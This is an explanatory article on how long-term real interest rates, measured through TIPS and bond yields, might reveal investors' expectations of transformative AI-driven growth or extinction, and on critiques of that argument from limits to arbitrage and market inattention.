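# Real interest rates as a signal of transformative AI and a constraint on the AI investment boom

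## Real interest rates and how they are measured

A real interest rate is the return on a loan minus expected inflation. Economists have brought it into the debate about artificial intelligence for two reasons.

Long-term real interest rates depend partly on how rich people expect to be in the future and whether they expect to be alive. Standard theory therefore implies that real rates would be very high if investors were confident that AI would soon bring explosive growth or human extinction, so real rates may be evidence of what investors expect from AI.

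The second reason is that data centres and power plants cost money years before they earn any, and the real rate is the base cost of financing them. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI investment will total $7.6 trillion over five years, according to a Reuters column. Companies raising that much compete with governments, home buyers and one another for the same savings, so the cost of capital may limit how fast they can build.

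The real interest rate is awkward to interpret because a high rate could be a sign that investors expect a great deal from AI, and it could also slow AI's development.

### Nominal and real rates

Suppose a saver lends $1,000 for a year at 5% and gets back $1,050. If prices rise by 2% over the year, that $1,050 will buy what about $1,029 buys today. The nominal rate, the one in the contract, is 5%, and the real rate is 2.9%. The usual shortcut is to subtract inflation from the nominal rate, which gives 3%.

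A lender has to decide whether to lend before knowing what inflation will be, so the real rate that matters for the decision depends on expected inflation. For most of history nearly all bonds were nominal, so economists had to estimate expected inflation, usually by projecting past inflation forward. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, give an example of how inaccurate this can be. In September 2023 US inflation over the previous year was 3.7% and falling fast. A simple backward-looking model would have forecast 3.7% for the year ahead, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. The choice of method alone would have caused an error of one percentage point, or 100 basis points, in the real rate.

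A bond is a loan that investors can resell. The issuer's promised payments do not change, so when investors want a higher return the price has to fall. The simplest case is a zero-coupon bond, which makes one payment at the end. If it pays one unit in *h* years and costs *V* today, its yield *y* is

y = V^(−1/h) − 1,

which is the form that Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, use. Take a bond that pays $100 in thirty years. A buyer who pays $41.20 for it earns 3% a year. If investors come to demand 4%, they will pay only $30.83, and the existing holder has lost a quarter of the bond's value. The same rise in yield takes less than 1% off the price of a one-year bond.

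### TIPS and breakeven inflation

Since 1997 the US government has also sold Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. According to TreasuryDirect, the Treasury's website for savers, the principal follows the Consumer Price Index, and every six months the holder receives half the bond's fixed annual interest rate on the adjusted principal. On $1,000 of TIPS with a 3% rate, the first payment is about $15. Once consumer prices have risen by 10%, the principal is $1,100 and the payment is $16.50. At maturity the Treasury repays the adjusted principal or the original $1,000, whichever is greater, which gives the holder some protection against deflation.

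Someone who buys such a bond at face value and holds it to maturity earns about 3% a year on top of inflation, whatever inflation turns out to be. The yield is therefore a real rate that requires no inflation forecast. The U.S. Treasury publishes these yields every business day in its *Interest Rate Statistics*, alongside those on nominal bonds, using price quotations that the New York Fed collects at about 3:30 p.m.

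On 2 December 2026, thirty-year TIPS yielded 3.28% and ordinary thirty-year Treasury bonds yielded 5.42%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Selected Interest Rates* (2026). The gap of 2.14 percentage points is called breakeven inflation because the two bonds return the same if consumer prices rise by about that much a year. If inflation is higher, the TIPS return more.

It is tempting to take the 2.14% as investors' forecast of inflation, and people often do. Kim, Walsh and Wei (2019), in *Tips from TIPS*, explain why it is an imperfect one. Holders of nominal bonds bear the risk that inflation will surprise them, and they may want extra yield for it, which widens the gap. TIPS are harder to sell in a hurry than ordinary Treasuries, and buyers may want extra yield for that, which narrows it. Hence:

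breakeven inflation = expected inflation + inflation risk premium − TIPS liquidity premium.

The liquidity premium has at times been large. According to the data behind the Federal Reserve's *Tips from TIPS* (2019), it was around one percentage point until 2003, fell to near zero by 2005, rose sharply in 2008–09, and then settled near zero again. During the financial crisis, the difficulty of trading TIPS pushed their yields up, and a researcher who read this as optimism about growth would have reached the opposite of the correct conclusion.

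### Why a thirty-year real yield is not a pure forecast

An investor who wants to lend for thirty years can buy a thirty-year bond or make thirty one-year loans in a row. If investors cared only about the average return, the long yield would equal the average of the short rates they expected. But short rates may differ from what they expect, and anyone who has to sell the long bond early may take the kind of loss worked out above. The extra yield that investors demand for holding the long bond is the term premium. If they expect short real rates to average 2% and the term premium is 0.8 points, the long real yield is 2.8%, which overstates the average short rate they expect. The premium can be negative when investors value long bonds as insurance against bad times.

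The model that Kim and colleagues use, as the Federal Reserve summarises it, divides a nominal yield into the expected real short rate, expected inflation, an inflation risk premium and a real term premium. Taking away breakeven inflation leaves the TIPS yield:

TIPS yield = expected real short rate + real term premium + TIPS liquidity premium.

Only the first term is a forecast. The other two can rise or fall without any change in investors' expectations about growth. If investors worried that the government might not repay in full, there would be a fourth term.

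Chow and colleagues judge the distortions in yields on inflation-linked bonds "plausibly not too large", and probably smaller than the errors from estimating expected inflation. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, are more cautious. They accept raw real yields as a first approximation, but say that shifting term and liquidity premiums greatly complicate it. The two positions are compatible because the importance of the distortions depends on the question. A premium of one percentage point hardly matters when checking whether real rates are anywhere near 20 or 30%, though it could fully explain a rise of one percentage point.

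Christensen and Rudebusch estimate the natural rate, or r*, which is the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances have faded. Because it cannot be observed, they apply statistical models to daily bond prices to remove the term premium and, in some versions, the liquidity premium. They then average the expected real short rate over a five-year period starting five years from now, when the effects of a current recession or oil shock should have passed.

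A cruder method uses bond yields without a model. If five-year TIPS yield 2% and ten-year TIPS yield 2.5%, these yields imply a return of about 3% a year over the second five years. Economists call that 3% a forward yield, and it still includes the premiums. Another method uses the Blue Chip survey, which collects professional forecasts of the Federal Reserve's policy rate and of inflation about five years ahead. Subtracting forecast inflation from the forecast policy rate gives an estimate of r*. Estimates of the level differ across methods, sometimes widely, but many show a rise of roughly one percentage point since 2020.

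### Saving, investment and the cost of capital

The real interest rate is the price that balances the supply of savings with the demand for them. Households and others with money to spare supply savings, and companies, home buyers and governments want to use them. In the Mercatus Center podcast interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin compared savings to apples, whose price rises when fewer are on offer.

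AI could raise the natural rate, r*, because people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and companies that expect AI to be profitable will want to borrow more. The Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr made both points in a 2026 speech that Christensen and Rudebusch quote, and he had already raised his own long-run estimate of r* modestly because of higher productivity. Other factors also affect the natural rate, including large government deficits, which raise it. In the decades before the pandemic, ageing populations, slower productivity growth, cheaper capital goods and heavy saving in emerging economies as a precaution against an uncertain future all helped to push it down.

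Both AI effects raise the real rate, but they move investment in opposite directions. When companies want to invest more, the rate and investment rise together. When households save less, the rate rises and investment falls, because less money is available to invest. So a high real rate does not by itself show that companies are short of capital, since it may instead reflect strong demand to invest.

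How much AI investment raises real interest rates also depends on how savers respond. If a slightly higher return draws out a lot of extra saving, AI companies can raise trillions of dollars without moving the rate much. Otherwise, the rate has to rise until some other borrowers, possibly people who wanted a mortgage, give up.

A company's cost of capital is the safe real rate, such as the TIPS yield, plus a premium for risk. Investors can earn the TIPS yield from the US government at very little risk, so they want a higher return for putting money into a data centre. If the safe rate is 3% and the risk premium is 5 percentage points, the cost of capital is 8%.

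Chow and colleagues point out that every asset price depends on the real rate, using the simple formula P = D/r, where *P* is the price, *D* the yearly profit and *r* the discount rate. A facility that earns $800 million a year for ever is worth $10 billion at a discount rate of 8%. If the safe rate rises by one percentage point and nothing else changes, the facility is worth $8.9 billion. If it costs $9.5 billion to build, the company would no longer build it. Real data centres do not earn money for ever, and their chips lose value within a few years, so the formula overstates the effect for them. Whatever raised the safe rate may also have raised expected profits, in which case the project could still go ahead.

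### The short run and the long run

Real rates that are too high slow growth over a year or two, but economists expect faster growth to go with higher real rates over decades. Both can be true because the short-run and long-run relationships have different causes.

Central banks can change the real interest rate in the short run. Suppose the Federal Reserve raises its nominal policy rate by two percentage points. Chow and colleagues explain that if all prices and wages adjusted immediately, inflation would also rise by two points and the real rate would not change. In practice, many companies change their prices only occasionally, and wages often stay the same for a year. Expected inflation therefore doesn't rise enough to offset the increase, and the real rate goes up. If it rises above the natural rate, households put off purchases, companies shelve projects, and output falls. A real rate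 of 3% would hold back an economy whose natural rate is 1%, but not one whose natural rate is 3%.

Over time, prices and wages adjust, and the effect of monetary policy on output fades. The interest rate then depends on saving and investment, through which growth affects the rate rather than the other way around.

Central-bank tightening can produce a negative correlation between short-term interest rates and growth over the following year, but that correlation is weak evidence about the long-run link. Andrews and Farboodi note that several earlier studies found a modest or negative relationship between growth and real rates, using shorter-term rates, different measures of inflation, or both. Tightening can also be mistaken for a signal about AI. If TIPS yields jump in a month when the Federal Reserve tightens, the likely cause is the tightening rather than a burst of enthusiasm for AI.

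Monetary policy distorts long-term real rates less than shorter-term ones. If investors expect the central bank to hold short-term real rates two points above the natural rate for two years, that adds 0.8 points to the average over five years but only about 0.13 points over thirty. This is a good reason to look at the longest maturities for evidence about growth, even though the term premium is a bigger concern there.

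### What "transformative AI" means

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, informally defined transformative AI as AI that affects the course of human history at least as profoundly as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Chow and colleagues start from this definition and make it more exact so that they can connect it to interest rates. They distinguish "aligned" transformative AI, whose goals match human values and which makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, from "unaligned" AI, which causes human extinction.

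The 30% figure comes from a 2021 report by the researcher Tom Davidson and is roughly a tenfold increase in the growth rate. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in less than three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. Chow and colleagues call the 30% figure a rough approximation.

AI could double the growth rate, displace a large part of the workforce and make its owners enormously rich, and still fall far short of this threshold. Halperin said in the Mercatus Center interview that even 5% growth would be astounding, but hard to detect in interest rates.

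Other economists define transformative AI differently. Andrews and Farboodi mean AI with a large and sustained effect on living standards, particularly through consumption or the risk of extinction, without specifying a growth rate. Caleb Maresca, in an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), means AI that can automate most human labour, and growth in his baseline case rises from 2% to 11%. An investor could be quite sure that Maresca's kind of transformative AI is coming and still think the kind that Chow and colleagues define is very unlikely. Evidence from bond yields against the 30% growth scenario therefore does not necessarily count against the 11% one.

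A thirty-year bond bought in 2026 makes its last payment in 2056, so investors who expect transformative AI in the 2070s have little reason to price that bond differently from investors who don't expect it at all.

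## The case that expected transformative AI would raise real interest rates

In 2020 and 2021, long-term real interest rates were below zero in much of the rich world. Basil Halperin was then arguing with friends in San Francisco who thought transformative AI was close, and he thought that if they were right, rates should be much higher. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site popular with people who worry about AI risk. Halperin said in a September 2025 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, that a debate with Leopold Aschenbrenner had inspired the post. Aschenbrenner later started a hedge fund to invest based on his views about AI.

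An academic paper followed in November 2023, and Andrews and Farboodi cite a June 2026 version. All of them make the same main claim, that expecting either explosive growth or extinction would raise long-term real rates.

### Why people would save less

People who expect to be far richer next year have little reason to save this year, because a dollar will matter less to them then, and people who expect humanity to be extinct next year have no reason to save at all. Both expectations make people want to lend less and borrow more, which raises the real interest rate.

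A person can spend next year's income early by borrowing from someone else, but not everyone can do this at once, because next year's goods don't exist yet. The interest rate therefore has to rise until people are content to spend only what the economy can produce now. This argument relies on people preferring to spread their spending over time rather than live modestly for years and then lavishly, a preference economists call consumption smoothing.

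An appendix to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for slightly different reasons. If AI turns out well, companies will want to borrow heavily to build chip factories and power plants. If it turns out badly, people will compete to spend their wealth while they still can. Halperin accepts that demand for investment matters too, and said on the Mercatus Center podcast in March 2026 that borrowing for data centres was probably already pushing rates up. But in the argument he makes with Chow and Mazlish, rates would rise even if AI required no extra investment.

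### The Ramsey rule

The Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, quantifies this reasoning. Suppose a household consumes C₀ this year and will consume C₁ next year. Its marginal utility, u′(C), is the extra satisfaction it gets from one more unit of consumption, which falls as consumption rises.

If the household saves one more unit this year, it loses u′(C₀). Next year it gets back 1 + r units, each worth u′(C₁). It also discounts next year's satisfaction at a rate ρ, because it is impatient. The household is content with its plans when the loss equals the gain:

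u′(C₀) = (1 + r) · u′(C₁) / (1 + ρ).

Economists usually assume that marginal utility is C^(−1/σ), where σ is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. If consumption grows at the rate g, then C₁ = (1 + g)C₀, and the condition becomes

1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^(1/σ).

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 + x) is close to x when x is small, gives the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ.

In their benchmark example, Chow and colleagues set σ = 1 and ρ = 1%. Growth of 1% then gives a real rate of 2%, which is close to what rich countries had at the time, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Suppose a household's spending will grow 30%, from $50,000 this year to $65,000 next year. When σ = 1, marginal utility is 1/C, so a dollar next year is worth only 50/65 as much to the household as a dollar now. It therefore wants $1.30 back for each dollar it lends, plus a little more for its impatience.

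The elasticity σ measures how readily people shift spending from one year to another. If the interest rate rises by one percentage point, a household with σ = 1 plans for its spending to grow one point faster. With σ = 0.5 it plans for only half a point more, so a much higher rate is needed before it will accept spending 30% less fast now than it will later be able to afford. Chow and colleagues note that economists usually choose values between 0.2 and 2, and the choice makes an enormous difference:

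| σ | Real rate with 1% growth | Real rate with 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6% | 151% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 61% |
| 1 | 2% | 31% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 16% |

The rule is exact only if interest compounds continuously. With yearly compounding and σ = 0.5, the 61% becomes 71%.

Nobody should treat 31% as a forecast, then. But even the 16% in the bottom row is more than three times the highest real rate in the data that Chow and colleagues used for their post, which never went above 5%. Their later cross-country estimates, which average 0.53 for 1/σ, would put the rate at about 17%. (In the forum post the rule appears as r = ρ + σg, with σ standing for the inverse of the elasticity. At σ = 1 the two versions give the same answer.)

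The real interest rate on a long-term bond reflects expected average growth over the bond's life. Suppose investors were certain that consumption would grow by 2% a year for twenty years and then by 30% a year for ten. With σ = 1 and ρ = 1%, the thirty-year real rate would be about 12% today, two decades before the boom. The argument holds whether growth speeds up gradually or suddenly, as long as people become much richer before the bond matures.

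### Extinction and the Euler equation

The Ramsey rule assumes that people know the future. The Euler equation, which is the more general version, allows for uncertainty:

1 = β · s · E[u′(C₁)/u′(C₀)] · (1 + r).

Here β measures patience (about 0.99 for a household that discounts the future by 1% a year), *s* is the probability that humanity survives the year, and E is the average over the futures in which it does.

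Since β and *s* multiply each other, a lower chance of survival has the same effect as greater impatience. Chow and colleagues give an extreme example. Suppose there is a 50% chance of extinction next year, and that otherwise your income will stay the same. If you borrow $10 at a real rate of 0%, you expect to repay only $5, because there is a 50% chance that you won't live to repay the loan. Borrowing is attractive until the rate reaches 100%, when you would owe $20 if you survive. Similarly, a 5% annual chance of extinction adds about five percentage points to the rate.

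The Euler equation also shows how bond prices depend on different possible futures. The stochastic discount factor is the value today of one unit of consumption in a particular future. It is low in futures where people are rich, high in those where they are poor, and zero if they are extinct. A safe bond pays the same amount in every future, so its price is the average of the stochastic discount factor across futures.

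Take a one-year bond that pays one unit, with σ = 1 and 1% impatience, and suppose that investors see three possibilities:

| Next year | Probability | Value today of one unit | Contribution to bond price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption grows 2% | 80% | 0.971 | 0.777 |
| Consumption grows 30% | 10% | 0.762 | 0.076 |
| Extinction | 10% | 0 | 0 |

The bond costs 0.853 and yields 17.3%, compared with 3.0% without AI. A 10% chance of the boom alone would raise the yield to 5.3%, and a 10% chance of extinction alone would raise it to 14.5%.

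Extinction has a larger effect than 30% annual growth over one year, but the two effects are nearly equal over thirty years. This is because thirty years of such growth would make the economy about 2,600 times its current size. With σ = 1, an extra unit of consumption would then be worth about 1/2,600 of what it is worth now.

Finance theory usually rules out a stochastic discount factor of exactly zero, because an asset that might pay something could then be free. Andrews and Farboodi point out that extinction may be an exception, since nobody alive today values a payment that arrives when everyone is dead. A post-scarcity economy, where everyone can already consume as much as they like, could be another exception.

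The argument works for extinction but not for disasters that leave survivors. Suppose the example has a 10% chance that consumption halves, instead of a chance of extinction, with no boom and a government that still repays its debts. A unit of consumption is worth 1.98 in the bad future, because people have only half as much. The bond then costs 1.07 and yields −6.7%. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that such disasters are generally thought to lower real rates, because people save more as a precaution. An investor who fears that AI will kill everyone and one who fears that it will wreck the economy could therefore push bond prices in opposite directions.

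There is little direct evidence that extinction risk raises interest rates, partly because no one can measure how that risk has changed. The best available evidence comes from studies of individuals. Chow and colleagues cite research in Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These results support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they can't show how much the interest rate would move if everyone faced the same risk at once.

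### When uncertainty lowers the rate

AI could also make future incomes harder to predict. If consumption growth follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve for its logarithm), the Euler equation simplifies to

r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²),

where Var is the variance of growth. The last term is the effect of precautionary saving. An extra dollar helps a poor household more than it helps a rich one, so people give more weight to the futures in which they are poor, and save to protect themselves.

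With ordinary uncertainty, this term is tiny. If σ = 1 and growth has a standard deviation of two percentage points, it lowers the rate by 0.02 points. But if investors expect average growth of 10% with a standard deviation of 40 points, the variance term is 8 points and the real rate is 1 + 10 − 8 = 3%. Certain growth of 2% would give the same rate, so investors' expectation of a boom could not be inferred from the interest rate alone.

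However, that much uncertainty includes a roughly one-in-six chance that consumption falls by a quarter or more. Uncertainty about AI can cancel out the effect of growth only if the people who buy bonds think AI could leave them worse off. Chow and colleagues show that, in this model, news that makes people richer in some futures and poorer in none always raises the rate. For example, if investors are unsure whether growth will be 2% or 30%, the rate will be lower than if they were certain of the average, but still higher than if they were certain of 2%.

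### Other economic models

The equations so far describe an economy with one representative household that lives forever. Real people die, lose their jobs and often can't borrow as much as they want. Chow and colleagues therefore check whether the result also holds in more realistic models.

In incomplete-markets models, people cannot insure themselves fully against personal misfortunes such as losing a job. They save extra as a precaution, which lowers the interest rate. In a benchmark case from the economist Iván Werning, the rule becomes

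r = ρ + g/σ − γ₁,

where γ₁ depends on the risk facing the household that most wants to save. Growth affects the rate exactly as much as before, but the rate starts from a lower level. This may help explain why the simple rule tends to give rates that are too high. With growth of 1.8% it implies 2.8%, while the thirty-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues therefore put more weight on how far the rate would change than on its level.

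The benchmark assumes that personal risk doesn't depend on how the whole economy is doing. A more complicated version relaxes this assumption, and faster growth still raises the rate if everything else stays the same. But AI might threaten people's jobs while making the economy grow, which would raise both g and γ₁. The model doesn't determine which effect would be larger.

Inequality raises a similar problem. If only a small elite in Silicon Valley expects to get rich, everyone else may go on saving. Chow and colleagues reply that wealthy investors have more influence on asset prices, so their desire to spend early would matter most. They also doubt that the whole economy could grow by 30% a year without most people benefiting. Their first reply is weaker if the newly rich mostly own shares while other people buy the bonds.

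In overlapping-generations models, people work, retire and die while new people are born. In a simple version with σ = 1, the rule becomes r = ρ + g + γ₄, where γ₄ depends on population growth and the share of income that goes to owners of capital. An extra percentage point of growth still raises the real interest rate by one point.

Recursive preferences separate dislike of risk from dislike of uneven spending over time. The standard formula uses σ for both, so a low σ increases the effects of both growth and uncertainty. With recursive preferences, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution still determines how growth affects the real interest rate, and extinction risk works as before.

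Chow and colleagues point out that interest rates can respond to transformative AI in advance even if households are short-sighted, as long as investors in financial markets are not. A trader who expects short-term rates to reach 30% in 2045 would be foolish to lend for thirty years at 3%, whatever households think about AI. Rates cannot respond in advance if nobody sees transformative AI coming, but it is enough for investors with plenty of money to see it.

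In some models, expecting faster growth doesn't raise interest rates. If people care only about how their spending compares with their neighbours', or if new products keep an extra dollar as valuable as ever, a richer future gives them no reason to save less. The prospect of extinction would still raise rates in both cases. The forum post claimed support from "every mainstream economic model", which was too strong for the growth half of the argument. The paper argues more carefully that the effect depends on whether AI lowers the marginal utility of consumption, which fast growth usually but not always does.

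### Why not look at share prices?

Chow and colleagues prefer interest rates to share prices as a measure of expectations about AI, even though shares in the companies that make the chips and models seem a more obvious place to look. Their main reason is that the prospect of either rapid growth or extinction would raise interest rates, whereas extinction would make shares worthless. An investor who becomes both more confident that powerful AI is coming and more afraid of it might therefore not pay any more for Nvidia shares.

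The companies that build transformative AI might also not keep the profits. OpenAI originally capped the returns its investors could earn, and a government might nationalise a company whose technology became powerful enough. Or the breakthrough might come from a private company whose shares the public can't buy.

Even if AI goes well and companies keep all their profits, faster growth could lower share prices. If dividends grow for ever at the same rate as the economy, the price of a share is

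P = D / (k − g),

where *D* is the coming year's dividend and *k* is the safe real rate plus a risk premium. Faster growth raises g, but it also raises the interest rate inside *k*.

Suppose ρ is 1% and the risk premium is 3%. With σ = 0.5, an increase in growth from 1% to 3% raises *k* from 6% to 10%, and the share price falls from 20 to about 14 times the dividend. With σ = 2, *k* rises only from 4.5% to 5.5%, and the price rises from about 29 to 40 times the dividend. With σ = 1, the two effects cancel and the price stays at 25 times the dividend.

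Faster growth therefore lowers share prices relative to dividends when σ is below one and raises them when it is above one. (One sentence in the paper's November 2023 draft reverses this, though the draft's example is correct.) According to Halperin in the Future of Life Institute interview, macroeconomists tend to think σ is below one and financial economists tend to think it is above one. The value of σ affects only how much interest rates rise, but it determines whether share prices rise or fall.

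Share prices can still help explain a change in interest rates. If real rates and chipmakers' share prices both rose sharply, that would fit an expected boom better than expected extinction. Wages are less useful, because they may not fall until AI can do people's jobs, whereas a thirty-year bond reflects what investors expect decades ahead.

### Distant AI or mistaken markets

When Chow and colleagues published their post, real rates were far below the levels in their examples. The US thirty-year real rate had averaged 0.7% during 2022, and in the autumn of 2021 the British government had sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond with a real yield of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next thirty to fifty years, or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

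They leaned towards the first explanation because of the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect the available information. Prices can still be wrong under this hypothesis, as long as nobody can reliably tell in which direction. One of their examples is the economist Armen Alchian, who worked out that the hydrogen bomb used lithium after noticing that the share price of lithium producers had soared. But lithium was already in use. It is much less clear that traders can price an unprecedented technology thirty years ahead, and Halperin himself accepts that markets are worse at distant forecasts.

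If the second explanation is right, there is a lot of money to be made. Chow and colleagues estimated how much by supposing that real rates should be three percentage points higher. Private investors held about $17 trillion of US Treasuries, whose prices would fall by roughly 4% for each point that rates rose, so a three-point rise would reduce their value by about $2 trillion. A little over half of that loss would fall on bonds with more than ten years to maturity, so Chow and colleagues put the value at stake at around $1 trillion.

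Someone who expects transformative AI soon could bet against long-term government bonds. The bet pays off only if other investors change their minds in time, which they might not do if extinction arrives without warning. Borrowing at low interest rates and spending the money now doesn't depend on other investors changing their minds. Chow and colleagues suggested that philanthropists with this view should consider borrowing to pay for work on AI safety.

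The post's two-way conclusion leaves out a third possibility, that investors expect transformative AI and price bonds sensibly but the theory connecting the two is wrong or incomplete. The post does mention the general difficulty, which economists call the joint hypothesis problem. Any test of whether prices are right also tests the model used to work out the right price. Low real rates therefore count against early transformative AI only to the extent that one trusts both the market and the Euler equation.

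By March 2026 Halperin was describing the argument in more modest terms. The thirty-year real rate had reached 2.75%, which he told the Mercatus Center was the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within the normal historical range. He called the comparison "a simple gut check" on the most extreme scenario, in which growth reaches something like 30% within a few years. He said investors did not seem confident that this would happen in the next five or ten years, or perhaps even in the next twenty. He thought a boom like the one in the late 1990s was quite possible in the meantime, with AI companies growing very quickly and the whole economy much more slowly. He also thought growth could accelerate dramatically in the longer run if AI came close to automating all human work.

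## The case that bond prices cannot reveal beliefs about transformative AI

Low real rates are evidence against early transformative AI only if investors who expected it would act on that belief, and if acting on it would mean lending less. Critics have disputed both assumptions since the 2023 forum post. Some argue that nobody can profit from correcting bond prices, or that hardly any bond traders have considered whether transformative AI is near. Others doubt that expecting it would make people lend less, because they might keep saving ahead of a boom or carry on as usual ahead of a catastrophe.

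### Winnings that arrive too late

Prices usually reflect news because people who act on it early can profit. Someone who hears early that a mining company has struck gold can buy its shares and sell them for more once the news spreads. An investor who foresees transformative AI has less reason to trade on that belief. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to collect the profit, and if it makes everyone extremely rich, the profit will hardly matter. The investor could stop saving and spend the money now, but even a billionaire's spending is too small to move the Treasury market. Economists call such obstacles limits to arbitrage, meaning anything that stops informed traders from correcting a wrong price.

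Chow, Halperin and Mazlish replied in the forum post *AGI and the EMH* (efficient market hypothesis) that the bet can pay off before AI arrives, as soon as enough other investors change their minds. The bet fails if extinction comes without any warning, but they thought this scenario required a very specific story about how AI would develop and a lot of scepticism about markets.

One commenter answered that this is a different bet, on when the rest of the world will notice, and that someone can consistently believe both that AI is close and that most investors will realise too late. A winning position is useless on the last day, so nobody will pay for it the day before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day back to the present unless many people become convinced while there is still time to enjoy the money. On this view, a low thirty-year yield shows only that investors don't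 expect many others to conclude in the next few years that humanity won't be alive in 2056, whatever they believe themselves.

If AI brings a boom, the reply is clearly stronger than the objection. Short-term interest rates would rise as growth took off, and long-term bond prices would fall near the start, when people still had plenty of uses for money. With σ = 1, a dollar would still be worth 77% as much to its owner after one year of 30% growth, but only 27% as much after five years.

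Whether bond prices would reflect a coming extinction depends on how much warning investors get. If years of visible disruption or serious accidents come first, some investors will have time to profit. Another reader of the post found it odd to imagine a world where "the accountants are on the dole" and yet no trader had noticed anything important. But if AI goes from seeming ordinary to killing everyone within weeks, no one will have that time, and bond prices could stay steady throughout.

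### What the bet costs

Betting against a bond, or shorting it, means borrowing it, selling it, and buying it back later to return to its owner. The thirty-year zero-coupon bond from earlier pays $100 in today's purchasing power and costs $41.20 at a real yield of 3%. If the yield jumps to 5%, the price drops to $23.14. The owner loses 44%, and someone who had shorted the bond makes $18.06.

As long as the bond's yield doesn't change, the short seller loses money, because the bond gains 3% a year in real terms as it approaches maturity. Interest on the cash from the sale covers part of this loss. If the cash earns a real return of 2% a year and the bond's owner charges 0.5% a year to lend the bond, the position loses about 1.5% a year. The table shows the total gain or loss, as a share of the original $41.20, for someone who keeps the same position open.

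| Years waited | Yield then jumps to 5% | Yield is still 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +44% | 0% |
| 5 | +36% | −8% |
| 10 | +25% | −18% |
| 15 | +8% | −31% |
| 20 | −14% | −46% |

After about seventeen years, even an investor who is right makes nothing, because the bond has too little time left for a higher yield to lower its price much. Replacing it with a new thirty-year bond every year avoids this. The yearly cost stays at about 1.5% and the gain from a jump in yields at over 40%, so the bet makes money on average if the yearly chance of a jump is above roughly 3.4%. That threshold is low for someone who expects transformative AI within a decade. But a small investor whose broker charges 5% a year to borrow the bond needs a yearly chance of about 14%.

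The calculation leaves out the possibility that yields fall. If the real yield dropped from 3% to 1%, the bond would cost $74.19 and the short seller would lose 80% of the original amount, nearly twice what they would gain if the yield rose by two points. Someone who is right about AI could easily suffer this loss, because fear of losing jobs could make people save more and push yields down. A fund may also have to close the position after a large loss, even if its forecast later proves correct.

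Chow and colleagues suggested shorting a fund of long-dated TIPS, and estimated that a three-point rise in real rates would cut its value by 60%. They multiplied the rise by the fund's duration of 20 years, which works well for small changes but overstates the loss from a large rise. A twenty-year zero-coupon bond whose yield rose from 1.6% to 4.6% would lose about 44%.

Anyone who took their advice and bet on higher real yields has probably done well. The thirty-year real yield rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 3.28% in early December 2026, so a thirty-year zero-coupon bond bought at the start would have lost roughly 30% of its real value. The bet would have made money whatever caused the rise, which makes it more attractive but also makes its success poor evidence that investors had come to expect transformative AI.

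Some investors who expect transformative AI may prefer to buy shares in AI companies. If they sell bonds to do so, they push bond yields up, but the sellers of those shares may put the money back into bonds.

### Whether bond traders think about AI

Market prices combine what traders know, and the most popular comment on the forum post argued that bond traders knew nothing relevant. It said that they had no probability of transformative AI in mind, and that a search of trading firms' internal messages would find no discussion of AI timelines and interest rates. Another commenter said that Jane Street, a large trading firm with many employees interested in AI risk, doesn't make multi-year bets on interest rates.

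Chow and colleagues replied that it makes little difference whether traders have considered the question and dismissed it or have never considered it. Either way, they are passing up enormous profits if transformative AI is close, and people look hard for such opportunities. Chow and colleagues also gave surprising examples of what market prices can reveal. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, share prices seem to have pointed to the company responsible before any official finding.

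The Challenger case is a weak guide to thirty-year bonds. An investigation was bound to establish who was responsible, so traders with a good guess could expect to profit fairly soon.

Covid-19 is a closer parallel, but readers of the post disagreed about what it showed. One noted that people on the same forum were warning of a pandemic on 26 January 2020, while US share prices didn't start to crash until about 20 February. Others thought the timing was reasonable, because 21 February was the first day that at least three countries outside China each reported ten or more new cases. Even if the first reader is right, investors were about a month late, a delay that hardly matters to the price of a thirty-year bond if AI develops over several years, but matters a great deal if the dangerous phase lasts only a few weeks.

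The claim that investors ignore AI altogether has become hard to defend. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin discussed an essay by the research firm Citrini that went viral in February 2026. It imagined AI destroying white-collar jobs and consumer demand by 2028, and share prices fell after it appeared, though it may not have been the cause. Halperin took the episode as a sign of how far ahead investors look, but doubted that the essay's economics made sense. If he is right on both counts, investors were paying attention to AI but judging the arguments poorly. Bond investors seem to pay attention too. Andrews and Farboodi found large movements in long-term yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, although yields mostly fell.

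Investors can follow AI products closely without considering the risk of extinction. In an appendix to the post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued against using share prices. One reader of the appendix objected more narrowly that fund managers earn money by picking assets that do better than others, and that no client pays an analyst to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%.

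A 10% chance of extinction over thirty years should lower the price of a thirty-year bond by about 10%, which raises its yield by only 0.36 percentage points. A manager who ignores the risk and pays full price will never lose by it, because the bond pays in full in every future where humanity survives. A manager who holds out for the lower price will earn less on bonds in those futures, unless other investors become worried too. Competition normally drives out traders who ignore a risk, but it may favour those who ignore extinction risk.

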